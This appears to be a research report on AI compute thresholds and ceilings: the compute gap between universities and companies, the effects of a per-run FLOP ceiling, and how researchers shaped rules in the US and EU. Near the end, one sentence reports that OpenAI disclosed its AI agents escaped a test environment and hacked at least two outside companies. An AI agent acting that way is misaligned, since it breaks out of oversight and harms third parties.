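Ahmed and Wahed (2020) coined the term "compute divide" in *The De-democratization of AI*. They collected 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and treated 2012 as a turning point, because a neural network trained on GPUs unexpectedly won a leading image-recognition contest that year. They estimated how many AI papers each kind of institution would otherwise have published, using conferences outside AI as a comparison. Large technology firms published 44 more papers per conference per year than expected, and the world's top 50 universities published 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published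 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published five fewer.

So there is a divide among universities as well as between universities and firms. The evidence that compute caused this divide is weaker. Ahmed and Wahed inferred compute's role from the wording of papers, and large firms also had better data and could pay staff more.

In 2023, the same two researchers and Neil Thompson of MIT reported that industry produced the largest models in any given year 96% of the time, as Eastwood recounts in *Study*. About 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry, up from 20% two decades earlier. That flow may since have reversed, according to Business Data Solutions' *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), a second-hand summary of a Stanford survey.

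*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) covers about 650 notable models. Among the quarter that used the most compute for their time, university labs built around 65% of the models in the early 2010s and around 10% by the early 2020s. At NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, teams with industry members reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did in 2021.

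Recent counts are even more lopsided. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), lists 87 notable models from industry in 2025, one from academia, and five from collaborations between the two. The list is hand-picked, so the exact ratio means little, but no plausible correction would put academia ahead.

The private sector owned 40% of AI computing capacity in 2019 and 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Private capacity grew 2.7-fold a year and public capacity 1.8-fold, so the ratio of private to public capacity grew by about half each year. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

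Universities still write most of the papers. Hao and colleagues counted 4,851 foundation-model papers with a senior author in academia and 1,425 with one in industry. The academic papers came from 611 institutions and the industry papers from 163, so both groups averaged eight or nine papers per institution. In AI research as a whole, Stanford HAI attributes 68% of 2024 publications to academia and 11% to industry. Industry contributed 19 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2022 and six in 2024, perhaps because companies now publish less of their best work.

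Universities can write most of the papers without setting the research agenda. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) studied about 9,250 AI papers with public code. Purely academic teams wrote most of them, but teams of academics and company researchers were more successful and tended to take up industry's questions. In language research, *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) found that academia's dominance as a source of knowledge weakened during major technological shifts. If that pattern holds, a halt that made such shifts rarer might help universities regain some influence.

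### What the ceiling alone would change

Suppose the largest company runs use 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how each ceiling would reduce a company's advantage over a week-long run on four A100s (3 × 10^20 FLOP) and over the largest British award of public computing time, if a team put all of it into one run (2 × 10^24):

| Ceiling (FLOP) | Largest company run, compared with a week on four A100s | Compared with the largest British award |
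| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 330,000 times as large | 50 times as large |
| 10^25 | 33,000 times | 5 times |
| 10^24 | 3,300 times | Equal |
| 10^22 | 33 times | Equal |

With a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per experiment, the academic teams with the most compute would match OpenAI in the size of a single run, but a typical group's runs would still be thousands of times smaller.

A ceiling would make results from small experiments count for more. A university that tests a training method at 10^22 FLOP today uses a ten-thousandth of the compute of a frontier run, and only a few companies can check whether the method still works at that larger scale. Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the largest runs would use only a hundred times as much compute as the university's test, and a team with time on a national machine could do the check itself. Universities have also contributed most through small experiments,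 as Barnett's list of innovations shows.

MIRI's agreement would take away much of this benefit, because its research restrictions would apply to small tests too.

Compute is also only part of the gap between universities and companies. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) see the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which two Google DeepMind researchers shared for predicting protein structures, as a sign that discovery is moving out of universities. But most of the ceilings under discussion would have allowed AlphaFold 2's final training run, and a well-funded university lab could repeat it today. DeepMind's advantage presumably came more from its staff and its many earlier trials.

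#### The number of experiments

A ceiling would not change how many more experiments companies can run than universities. OpenAI's spending on research and training compute in 2024 would have paid for about 5,000 runs of 10^24 FLOP, while the largest British award would cover two. The ratio of 2,500 to one would be the same under a lower ceiling. This gap matters most for trial-and-error research, and it will matter more as AI systems become able to design and run experiments with little human help.

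A per-experiment ceiling would also make pooling less useful. Universities can come closest to matching a company by combining their resources to train one model, as the volunteers behind BLOOM and the Swiss consortium behind Apertus did. Under the ceiling, fifty universities training a joint model would have the same compute limit for that model as a single company that could train thousands of models of that size.

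The same problem would affect Ahmed's proposal for an international AI centre modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. According to Eastwood, Ahmed hopes the centre would train models on larger and more diverse datasets. Under a ceiling, the centre could still use more diverse data, but training on more text would require a smaller model.

#### Would it free chips for others?

If companies could no longer do their largest runs, they might need fewer chips, and prices might fall. The potential gain for academics is large compared with the computing they have. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so 1% of it would equal about 30 machines the size of Britain's Isambard-AI.

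A ceiling may not free much compute for universities. The top frontier developers probably do not use most of the world's AI compute, as Epoch AI points out, so a limit on their largest runs would free only a fraction of it. The companies might then use those chips to serve existing models to customers or to run more experiments below the ceiling. Lower prices would help academics who can pay for computing, but most have no budget for renting it.

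### Companies would keep their old models

Anyone who owned a model above the ceiling when it took effect would have something nobody else could legally build. Scher and colleagues explain that MIRI's agreement exempts such models because the weights of many are already public, which makes banning their use impractical. The companies that trained the most capable closed models would keep them.

A ceiling could stop newcomers from catching up with companies that trained large models before it took effect. If a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP had taken effect after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 but before DeepSeek trained V3 in 2024, OpenAI could have continued to sell GPT-4, but DeepSeek could not have built V3. Brookings warns that when a few firms hold the leading models, the usual harms of monopoly may follow, including weaker competition in research. At present, a rival can end such a lead by training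 a better model.

A company could also use its large model to generate training data for smaller models that stay under the ceiling, if the rule counted only training compute. A university could do this with an open-weight model, but not with a better one that its owner kept private.

These advantages come from exempting existing models. A government could ban those models instead, as the 2023 draft treaty would. A ban would narrow the gap between companies and universities, but researchers would lose Apertus 70B, Olmo 3 32B and every other large open-weight model, as well as GPT-4.

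A ceiling would keep the gap in the largest models roughly where it is, but it would also make the companies' lead permanent. Without a ceiling, the ratio of private to public capacity has been growing by about half each year, which compounds to more than sevenfold in five years. A university that was falling further behind would therefore be better off under a ceiling, while a start-up or government that expected to catch up would be worse off.

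### What universities would have left to study

A model release can create a field of research. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, when training even a mid-sized version could be too expensive for an academic project. Researchers called the study of it "BERTology". Besiroglu and colleagues found that NeurIPS papers studying BERT or its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65, about 3% of the conference's papers.

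Academics depend on released models even more now. A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would interrupt only the release of the largest models, since companies could still release models of DeepSeek-V3's size. A ceiling of 10^24 would also stop successors to small models such as Qwen3 8B, and a ceiling of 10^23 would stop even successors to the 4-billion-parameter version, at least until better methods made up for the reduced compute.

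A ceiling might also make companies less willing to release models they already had. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, firms publish models to attract staff, to get outsiders to improve and test them, or to weaken a competitor that is ahead. A firm gives up less by publishing a model that will soon be out of date. A model that nobody could legally replace would hold its value for much longer, so its owner would have more reason to keep it private. This effect could begin as soon as companies expected a ceiling. Firms behind the leader would still have a motive to release their models.

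#### What the existing stock would allow

Besides testing and examining existing models, researchers could retrain them to a considerable extent. Under MIRI's post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, the amount of new text that a 70-billion-parameter model could learn from in one run is:

10^23 ÷ (6 × 70 × 10^9) ≈ 2.4 × 10^11 tokens

That is about 240 billion tokens, or about 24 billion without approval. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the limit would be about 2 trillion. These amounts would be enough to teach a model about recent events or to improve it in a language that has little written text, but not to repeat what the Swiss consortium did for Apertus 1.5.

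The stock of existing models has two weaknesses as research material. According to Stanford HAI, companies offered 45 of the 95 notable models of 2025 through an interface to their own servers, so scientists studying one of these models lose it when the company turns it off. The developers of 80 of the 95 did not release the training code, so researchers can learn little from those models about how training produced their behaviour. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend agreed rules for giving outside researchers closer access to private models, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Under a ceiling, such access might be the only way to study the largest models during the halt.

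#### How quickly it would lose its value

Interest in a particular kind of model can fade within three years. In 2022, models that classify text, represent it as numbers or process audio accounted for nearly 70% of downloads among top models on Hugging Face, the main model-sharing site. By 2025 their share had fallen below 6%, and text and image generators had largely replaced them.

That change happened because developers kept producing better models. If a ceiling stopped everyone from doing so, existing models would remain in use for longer, and research on them would stay relevant and might even catch up. In 2025, 95 notable models came out, an average of one every four days. The median academic project in Hao's survey lasted 123 days, so about 30 more notable models would have come out during such a project. Chesterman and Loy want universities to concentrate on judging and checking knowledge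 instead of competing at the frontier, and slower progress at the frontier would give them more time to do it.

If methods continued to improve, new models trained below the ceiling would eventually replace the old ones. The usual estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold a year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match gpt-oss-120B about a year and a half after that model was trained, and Llama 3.1 405B a little over three years after it was trained, both in or around 2027. With a ceiling of 10^23 FLOP, each match would come about two years later. On these figures, a ceiling alone would interrupt the supply of models for a few years.

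MIRI's restrictions on algorithmic research are meant to prevent this kind of catching up. If they worked, academics might have to rely on the same models for decades. The models' factual knowledge would be the easiest part to update, but researchers would find it harder to study anything that depends on a new design, such as whether a safety method developed for today's language models works on a different kind of system.

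### Permission, inspection and poorer countries

Approval rules would burden small groups most. A run of 10^22 FLOP, where MIRI's approval band begins, costs only about $10,000. Scher and colleagues propose that American and Chinese inspectors be present at the site to approve each run in the band. A company with thousands of runs in one data centre could spread the cost of resident inspectors over all of them. For a university doing one such run a year, the inspectors' visit could cost more than the computing.

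AI computing power is divided even less equally among countries than among institutions. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, compiled data on 500 machines and found that the United States had about 75% of their total performance. China had 15%, according to Epoch AI figures reprinted by Human Progress, so all other countries shared about 10%.

A ceiling would prevent most of those countries from ever building a model as large as the ones American and Chinese companies already had. They could still download and adapt open-weight models. Under MIRI's draft, they would also depend politically on the United States and China, which have nine-tenths of the computing power. Either country could refuse any run in the approval band and veto decisions by the agreement's technical body. Countries that stayed outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment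 for making them.

A country with almost no chips might still gain from joining, since Scher and colleagues suggest offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as an incentive. They accept that their plan centralises control and could help authoritarian governments, but argue that the present course is worse, because a private company that built and controlled a superintelligence could leave power with perhaps one to ten people. This is a good reply for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it has little force for readers who doubt that it is close and see mainly a permanent advantage for two governments and their companies.

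### Public supercomputers

Academics have been able to attempt large runs mainly by using public machines. According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the largest self-supervised model that an academic-led team had trained was ProtT5-XXL, a protein model. The team needed the supercomputers of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American government centre, to train it, and still used less than 1% of the compute behind the largest company model.

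A ceiling would rule out the largest AI runs these machines can do. With a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, Isambard-AI would have to start a new run about every five days. With a ceiling of 10^22 FLOP, it could complete 18 of the largest legal runs in a day, or about 600 runs of the size that four A100s can complete in a week.

A ceiling would change little for most users of Isambard-AI, since many small projects could still share the machine just as easily. Its expensive fast connections between chips would be less useful, because they matter most when thousands of chips work on one model. Climate and physics simulations, which a ceiling on machine learning would not cover, would still need them.

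However, the case for building more such machines would change. Governments fund them partly for national competitiveness, and ministers could no longer promise that a new supercomputer would produce a national rival to the leading models. Besiroglu and colleagues would prefer public computing to support research that industry neglects, such as work on safety and on how models work, open models for neglected diseases or minority languages, and risky ideas that might lead to new approaches to AI. A ceiling of 10^24 would allow nearly all of this. MIRI's research restrictions would threaten the search for new approaches, because one of their purposes is to stop people from finding such approaches.

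If no run could exceed 10^22 FLOP, a university could do the largest legal experiment on 16 H100s in under three weeks, and governments could reasonably buy many small clusters instead of a few large ones. But the hardware rules in MIRI's draft would require any group of chips above that size, including every supercomputer, to be in a declared facility. A country with too many sites to monitor would have to move its chips into fewer. Germany, for example, has dozens of academic clusters. Inspectors would have to visit each one above the limit, or the government would have to close it and move its chips.

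Under the draft, countries should also avoid housing AI chips with other computing equipment. Many university machines, such as Frontera in Texas, combine the two. Universities would have to separate such systems or seek an exception. National centres could adapt more easily, since they already have large sites, professional staff and procedures for allocating computing time. For many academics, these centres would become the only practical source of computing above 16 H100s, so the gap between rich and poor universities would depend heavily on how the centres allocated it.

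## How have researchers influenced where compute thresholds are set?

Researchers have won exemptions and softer definitions more often than they have changed a threshold. Since 2023, lawmakers and officials in Brussels, Washington and three American states have written compute thresholds into their rules. The main threshold changed between draft and final text only once, when the European Commission in 2025 raised its threshold for presuming a model to be "general-purpose" from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP. It isn't clear who persuaded the Commission.

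All of these are reporting thresholds, so a developer who crosses one may still train. Most are also far above the amount of compute universities use. The American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, for example, is about fifteen times what the Swiss consortium used for Apertus 70B. The campaigns around these thresholds show how researchers bargain over paperwork, liability and access to other people's models, but they are much weaker evidence of how researchers would respond to a ban on their own experiments.

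| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties above it | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US executive order, 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Report training plans, security and test results | Nothing, until President Trump revoked the order |
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models, 2025 | 10^23 | Document the model (unless it is open-source) and summarise its training data | The number rose from 10^22 |
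| EU AI Act, systemic risk, 2024 | 10^25 | Assess risks, test, report incidents | The Act exempts pure research |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | 10^26 and a cost of $100 million | Safety plan, means of shutdown, audits | Legislators added cost tests; the governor vetoed the bill |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Transparency reports, incident reports | The number stayed |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | 10^26 | Transparency reports, incident reports | The number stayed; universities are exempt |
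| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | 10^26 | As in California, plus yearly audits | The number stayed |

### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the first working compute threshold, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-review article. The order's text in the Federal Register (2023) required companies to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected it from theft and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters with a peak speed of at least 10^20 FLOP/s also had to report them. These figures were to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce set others.

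The general and cluster thresholds were out of reach for universities. A cluster of that speed would need about 100,000 H100s, roughly eighteen times as many chips as Isambard-AI has. The biological threshold was much closer to academic work. Heim (2024) noted in *(Training) Compute Thresholds* that no publicly known model had passed 10^26 by April of that year, but that one appeared to have passed the biological threshold. ESM3 exceeds it about tenfold and Evo 2 about twentyfold. However, only "companies" had to report models, whereas individuals and other organisations also had to report clusters, so a university or non-profit could have argued that its models were outside the rule.

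Scholars and AI companies had both supported a compute threshold. The order does not explain how its drafters chose the figures, so any influence researchers had on them is guesswork. Opponents did not change the figures. The AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and universities, lobbied against the order, as Field (2025) reported in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

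Researchers had a formal say on the related question of how to treat models with downloadable weights. The order told the Commerce Department to consult academics, companies and others about it. In July 2024 an agency of the department recommended monitoring these models for danger instead of restricting them. Many academics had wanted that result, but so had companies that release models.

Trump's June 2026 order on frontier AI contains no compute figure. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government asks companies under the order to submit their most advanced models for a voluntary review, and officials will decide which models qualify by testing their cyber capabilities.

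### Europe's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, counting pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The developer must then assess and reduce risks to society at large, test the model and report serious incidents. The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can change the threshold as methods improve.

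Academic projects come closer to this threshold than to the American one. Training Apertus 70B took about two-thirds of 10^25 FLOP, and Germany's JUPITER supercomputer could pass 10^25 in about twelve days if one team had the whole machine.

The Act does not apply to models that people develop and put into service solely for scientific research. European governments had agreed on a version of this exemption in December 2022, a year before negotiators settled on a compute threshold, so it cannot have been a concession in a dispute about the threshold. The exemption is also narrow, since a university that publishes a model for anyone to build into a product would have trouble claiming that research was the model's only purpose.

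A second provision reduces the paperwork for open-source models below 10^25 FLOP. Open-source developers had asked for lighter treatment. In July 2023, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and several other organisations published a joint paper urging legislators to protect open development. The law partly matches this documented request, which is better evidence of influence than timing alone. It doesn't prove that the paper led to the provision, since some European companies and governments wanted the same thing.

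The lower threshold determines which models count as general-purpose. According to *EU Commission* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, the Commission's working paper gave 10^22 FLOP as the example, and the final guidelines give 10^23. Both texts also consider what the model can produce. The working paper specifies text or images, while the final guidelines specify language, or images or video generated from text. Freshfields, another law firm, points out that fewer models would qualify than developers had expected.

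Under the draft figure, the Commission would have presumed that Pythia 12B, Hubble 8B and Delphi's largest run were general-purpose models. All three are below the final figure, but Snowball and BLOOM are still above it. Evo 2 used more than twenty times the final figure but probably isn't covered, because it produces DNA sequences instead of language. Open-source projects above the final figure are exempt from the technical documentation requirement, but they must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, though fully open projects already release the data itself.

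The European Commission held a public consultation between the working paper and its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), and the threshold rose afterwards. A higher threshold would have suited university groups, but it also suited companies with small models. The increase is equally consistent with researchers persuading the Commission, companies persuading it, or officials changing their own minds.

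The guidelines are also fairly lenient toward people who modify existing models, who take on the original developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The upgrade to Apertus 1.5 used about an eighth of the original compute for the larger model and about a quarter for the smaller one. An outside group could have made either upgrade without taking on those duties, but MIRI's post-training ceiling would have forbidden both.

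### California: academics on both sides

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and an amendment later limited it to those that also cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan, a way to shut the model down, and outside audits. The state could have sued them over serious harm.

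The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had recently co-founded an AI company, argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that the bill would damage academic research and open-source development. She said developers would release fewer models if they were held responsible for what others did with them. Faculty and students at the University of California made a similar argument in an open letter. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote in support of the bill, calling it a bare minimum. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies backed it in September.

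No university was close to training a model that SB 1047 covered. The academics who opposed it were defending their supply of models from companies, which most of their work depends on. A compute ceiling would threaten that supply much more directly than the bill did, so the same people would presumably object to a ceiling even if it were far above the compute they use in their own runs.

The 10^26 figure stayed in the bill after the campaign, but the rules on fine-tuning changed. Under the final bill, a developer who fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for a new one only if the work used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. That compute figure is about 36 times what the Swiss consortium used to upgrade its largest model. Wiener presented the cost test as protection for people who build on open-source models, which answered a public complaint from open-source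 developers. However, press reports at the time gave Anthropic much of the credit for the last round of amendments. The change is therefore good evidence that legislators heard the complaint, but it does little to show that they heard it from academics.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. Critics of compute thresholds had made the same argument, but he could have reached that view without them. Taken literally, his objection would have meant regulating more models, not raising the threshold.

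Researchers had their clearest influence after the veto. Newsom asked Li, the Berkeley computer scientist Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, to lead an expert group on frontier AI. In their report, published in June 2025, they favoured transparency requirements and treated training compute as a useful measure that works best combined with others. Wiener drew on the report in writing SB 53, and Newsom referred to it when he signed the bill in September. The new law combines a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with a revenue test, so the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The academics thus helped decide what the compute threshold would trigger and for whom, but the threshold itself stayed the same as in SB 1047.

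California's SB 53 has no broad exemption for universities, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). No academics in the state needed one yet. The law instead offers them more computing through CalCompute, a new public computing cloud.

### New York: an exemption from the start

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with the university exemption already in it. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered models that used more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered "distilled" models, which are trained to imitate a frontier model, if the training cost more than $5 million. At about a million dollars per 10^24 FLOP, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than Apertus 70B used.

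Even so, the distillation clause would not have applied to a university or a non-profit such as Ai2. The duties applied only to "large developers", who had spent over $100 million on training frontier models. The bill also exempted accredited colleges and universities when they were doing academic research, but this had no practical effect because no university had spent anywhere near that much.

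The AI Alliance still opposed the bill, arguing in a letter to legislative leaders that it would block the release of frontier open-source models, make developers liable for uses they could not control, and rely on "outdated metrics like FLOPs". From 23 November the group ran advertisements against the bill. Field estimates that they cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people.

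The group's members include Meta and IBM, as well as Cornell, New York University and Carnegie Mellon. Field asked the universities whether they knew about the advertisements. Only Northeastern replied, and it had no comment by the time of publication. The universities' membership is therefore weak evidence of what their researchers thought.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much-altered version of the RAISE Act in December. It no longer prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the signed version also left out distilled models. The San Francisco Public Press places the rewrite amid a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign funded by Californian technology interests,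 which was far larger than the AI Alliance's advertising. The Alliance got weaker duties but failed to get the compute threshold removed. The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) keeps the threshold at 10^26 operations, counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, and drops the cost test.

The exemption changed as well. The New York State Senate's *Section 1426 Exceptions* (2026), which takes effect in January 2027, exempts academic research on AI models by accredited universities in New York from the entire law, along with Empire AI, a computing consortium in the state. The earlier bill had not limited the exemption to universities in New York or mentioned Empire AI. The change appears to have been made to protect the state's own institutions, but the idea of exempting universities predates the advertising campaign by at least five months.

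Illinois set the same threshold in July 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) reports that the Illinois law was modelled on California's and endorsed by OpenAI. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP today, but the law firm cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. JUPITER could reach that level in about four months, so a public research project might eventually benefit from an exemption.

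Legislators appear to have kept the 10^26 threshold largely because others had used it before them. If negotiators of an international agreement did the same, the first ceiling in a serious draft could last a long time, whatever the evidence for it. Researchers who wanted a different number would need to act before that draft was written.

### Is compute the right thing to measure?

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, set out the best-known objections in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed number will soon pick out the wrong models. Small models often beat much larger ones from a year or two earlier. One of her examples is Meta's Llama 3 8B, which outperforms Falcon 180B, a model from the previous year. By the usual formula,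 their training compute was:

Llama 3 8B: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

Falcon 180B: 6 × (180 × 10^9) × (3.5 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

A limit of 10^24 FLOP would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

Hooker also points out that much of a model's ability comes from things that a count of training operations misses, such as better data, access to tools and extra computation when the model answers a question. It is also not possible to reliably predict which abilities will appear at a given level of compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives the example of early GPT-3 models, which could barely do arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when they improved abruptly. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, but the article replies that all-or-nothing outcomes are often what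 matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes.

She would prefer thresholds that change as the field does, such as one that always covers the top few percent of models, and would combine compute with other measures of risk. Such a threshold would rise as companies trained larger models, whereas a ceiling meant to hold capabilities constant would have to fall.

Lennart Heim, an AI governance researcher, had already answered many of these points in April 2024, and he and Leonie Koessler developed the reply that August in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accept that compute is a crude guide to risk, but defend it as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, with the real judgement left to later tests. They cite advantages that MIRI also cites, such as that compute is known before training begins. They add that compute is hard to game, because although a developer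 can tune a model to a benchmark, using less compute with the same methods generally makes the model less capable.

Both sides would use other evidence besides compute, so they disagree less than it seems. They differ over how much harm results when compute is a poor guide to which models are dangerous. If a harmless model crosses a reporting threshold, its developer has to produce some documents and run some tests, whereas a ceiling would stop anyone from training it. Heim calls a threshold a "trigger" for further scrutiny, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* warns against treating it as an end in itself. Their defence of thresholds does not extend to a ceiling, which blocks a model without further scrutiny.

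MIRI bases its case instead on the argument that a test after training may come too late. Hooker's evidence does not support a higher ceiling, either. If small models can become dangerous, governments have to set a lower ceiling or restrict research on methods in addition to compute, which is what MIRI proposes.

Heim also counts it as an advantage that thresholds spare academics and small firms, because only rich organisations can afford runs above them. This is true of a threshold at 10^26 FLOP and mostly true at 10^25, but a ceiling at 10^24, where MIRI would put it, would not spare the largest fully open models.

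The two sides also disagree about whether thresholds should fall as methods improve. Heim doubts that a reporting threshold must fall, partly because the most advanced developers reach a dangerous capability first, which gives others time to prepare defences before it spreads. This reasoning suits risks such as cyberattacks, where defenders can catch up, but it would do little to reassure someone who fears that the first superintelligence would be beyond anyone's control.

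### Researchers who want lower limits

Other researchers have pushed for limits far stricter than any in law. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Bengio and Russell signed it, but no major laboratory stopped. The letter defined its limit by a model instead of a number of FLOP, but GPT-4 was trained with well under 10^26 FLOP, so the signatories wanted a temporary ceiling lower than the threshold that Biden's order set seven months later.

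The institute's next large appeal, in October 2025, included no yardstick. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it would be safe. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and the two most-cited scientists of all time.

MIRI's researchers are unusual in naming specific thresholds. A commenter on MIRI's post explaining them suggested that existing laws had set their thresholds "by political feasibility rather than safety analysis". A member of the MIRI team agreed and said the post had focused on the safety analysis. The history of the 10^26 threshold gives this view some support, although political feasibility and safety analysis could both have led to that figure in 2023, when no known model had reached it.

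Another commenter thought superintelligence might be possible with as little as 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on one H100. The commenter argued that no government could enforce a ceiling that low, so a plan should not depend on one.

#### The staff letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the American government to back international work on the methods and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

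Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes two events that preceded the letter. In June, Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

In the letter, the signatories did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that many of the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, verified by a third party, rather than a pause itself. He said this was because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind less careful rivals. Micah Carroll of OpenAI went further, writing that the world might urgently need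 a coordinated slowdown "or an indefinite ban on AI development".

The signatories were a small minority of their companies' staff. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), quotes a first-day count of 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior people were more likely to sign. Anthropic's share may be higher partly because its chief executive had signed, which made signing safe.

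The letter drew several criticisms. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, thought the companies could simply stop. Others suspected that the largest companies wanted to shut out competitors, a charge that The Next Web calls unproven. Nate Soares of MIRI objected that the letter was too mild, because it referred to "emerging risks" and oversight when the danger was that AI would wipe out humanity. Days earlier, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others had backed a letter in favour of open-weight models, which many academics rely on.

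For universities, the most important word in the statement is "frontier". The signatories want to be able to slow automated research at a few companies. Their request would not require a limit on a doctoral student's experiments, and it contains no number that could be turned into such a limit.

#### What followed

Within six weeks, the sponsors of the laws in California, New York and Illinois urged the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). Their call to pace the frontier echoes the staff letter, but they do not mention the letter, and the hacking incidents they do mention would be enough to explain the proposal. They proposed no change to the 10^26 threshold in their own laws.

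Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines it as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had rules in place. The sponsors' summary gives no compute figure for the pause, so researchers could not tell from it whether their work would have to stop.

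David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, wants an immediate, indefinite and international moratorium. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) describes a plan from a team of 26 researchers to stop making chips that can train AI and build chips that can only run approved models. He expects governments could find and control more than 99.9% of the existing chips.

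This academic's proposal could restrict universities more than any ceiling discussed so far. A ceiling of 10^22 FLOP would still allow most academic training runs, but if inference-only chips replaced a university's GPUs, its researchers could not train even a small model on the new chips and could run only approved models.

So far, pressure for lower limits has not changed any legal threshold. It has changed what company leaders are willing to propose, as the autumn's statements from Amodei and OpenAI show, but those proposals use waiting periods, perplexity and capability tests.

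### Two older cases: DNA and encryption

In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The following February, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety precautions based on the estimated risk, but they continued to rule out the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into rules for the research it funded, and relaxed those rules as experience showed that the work was safer than many had feared.

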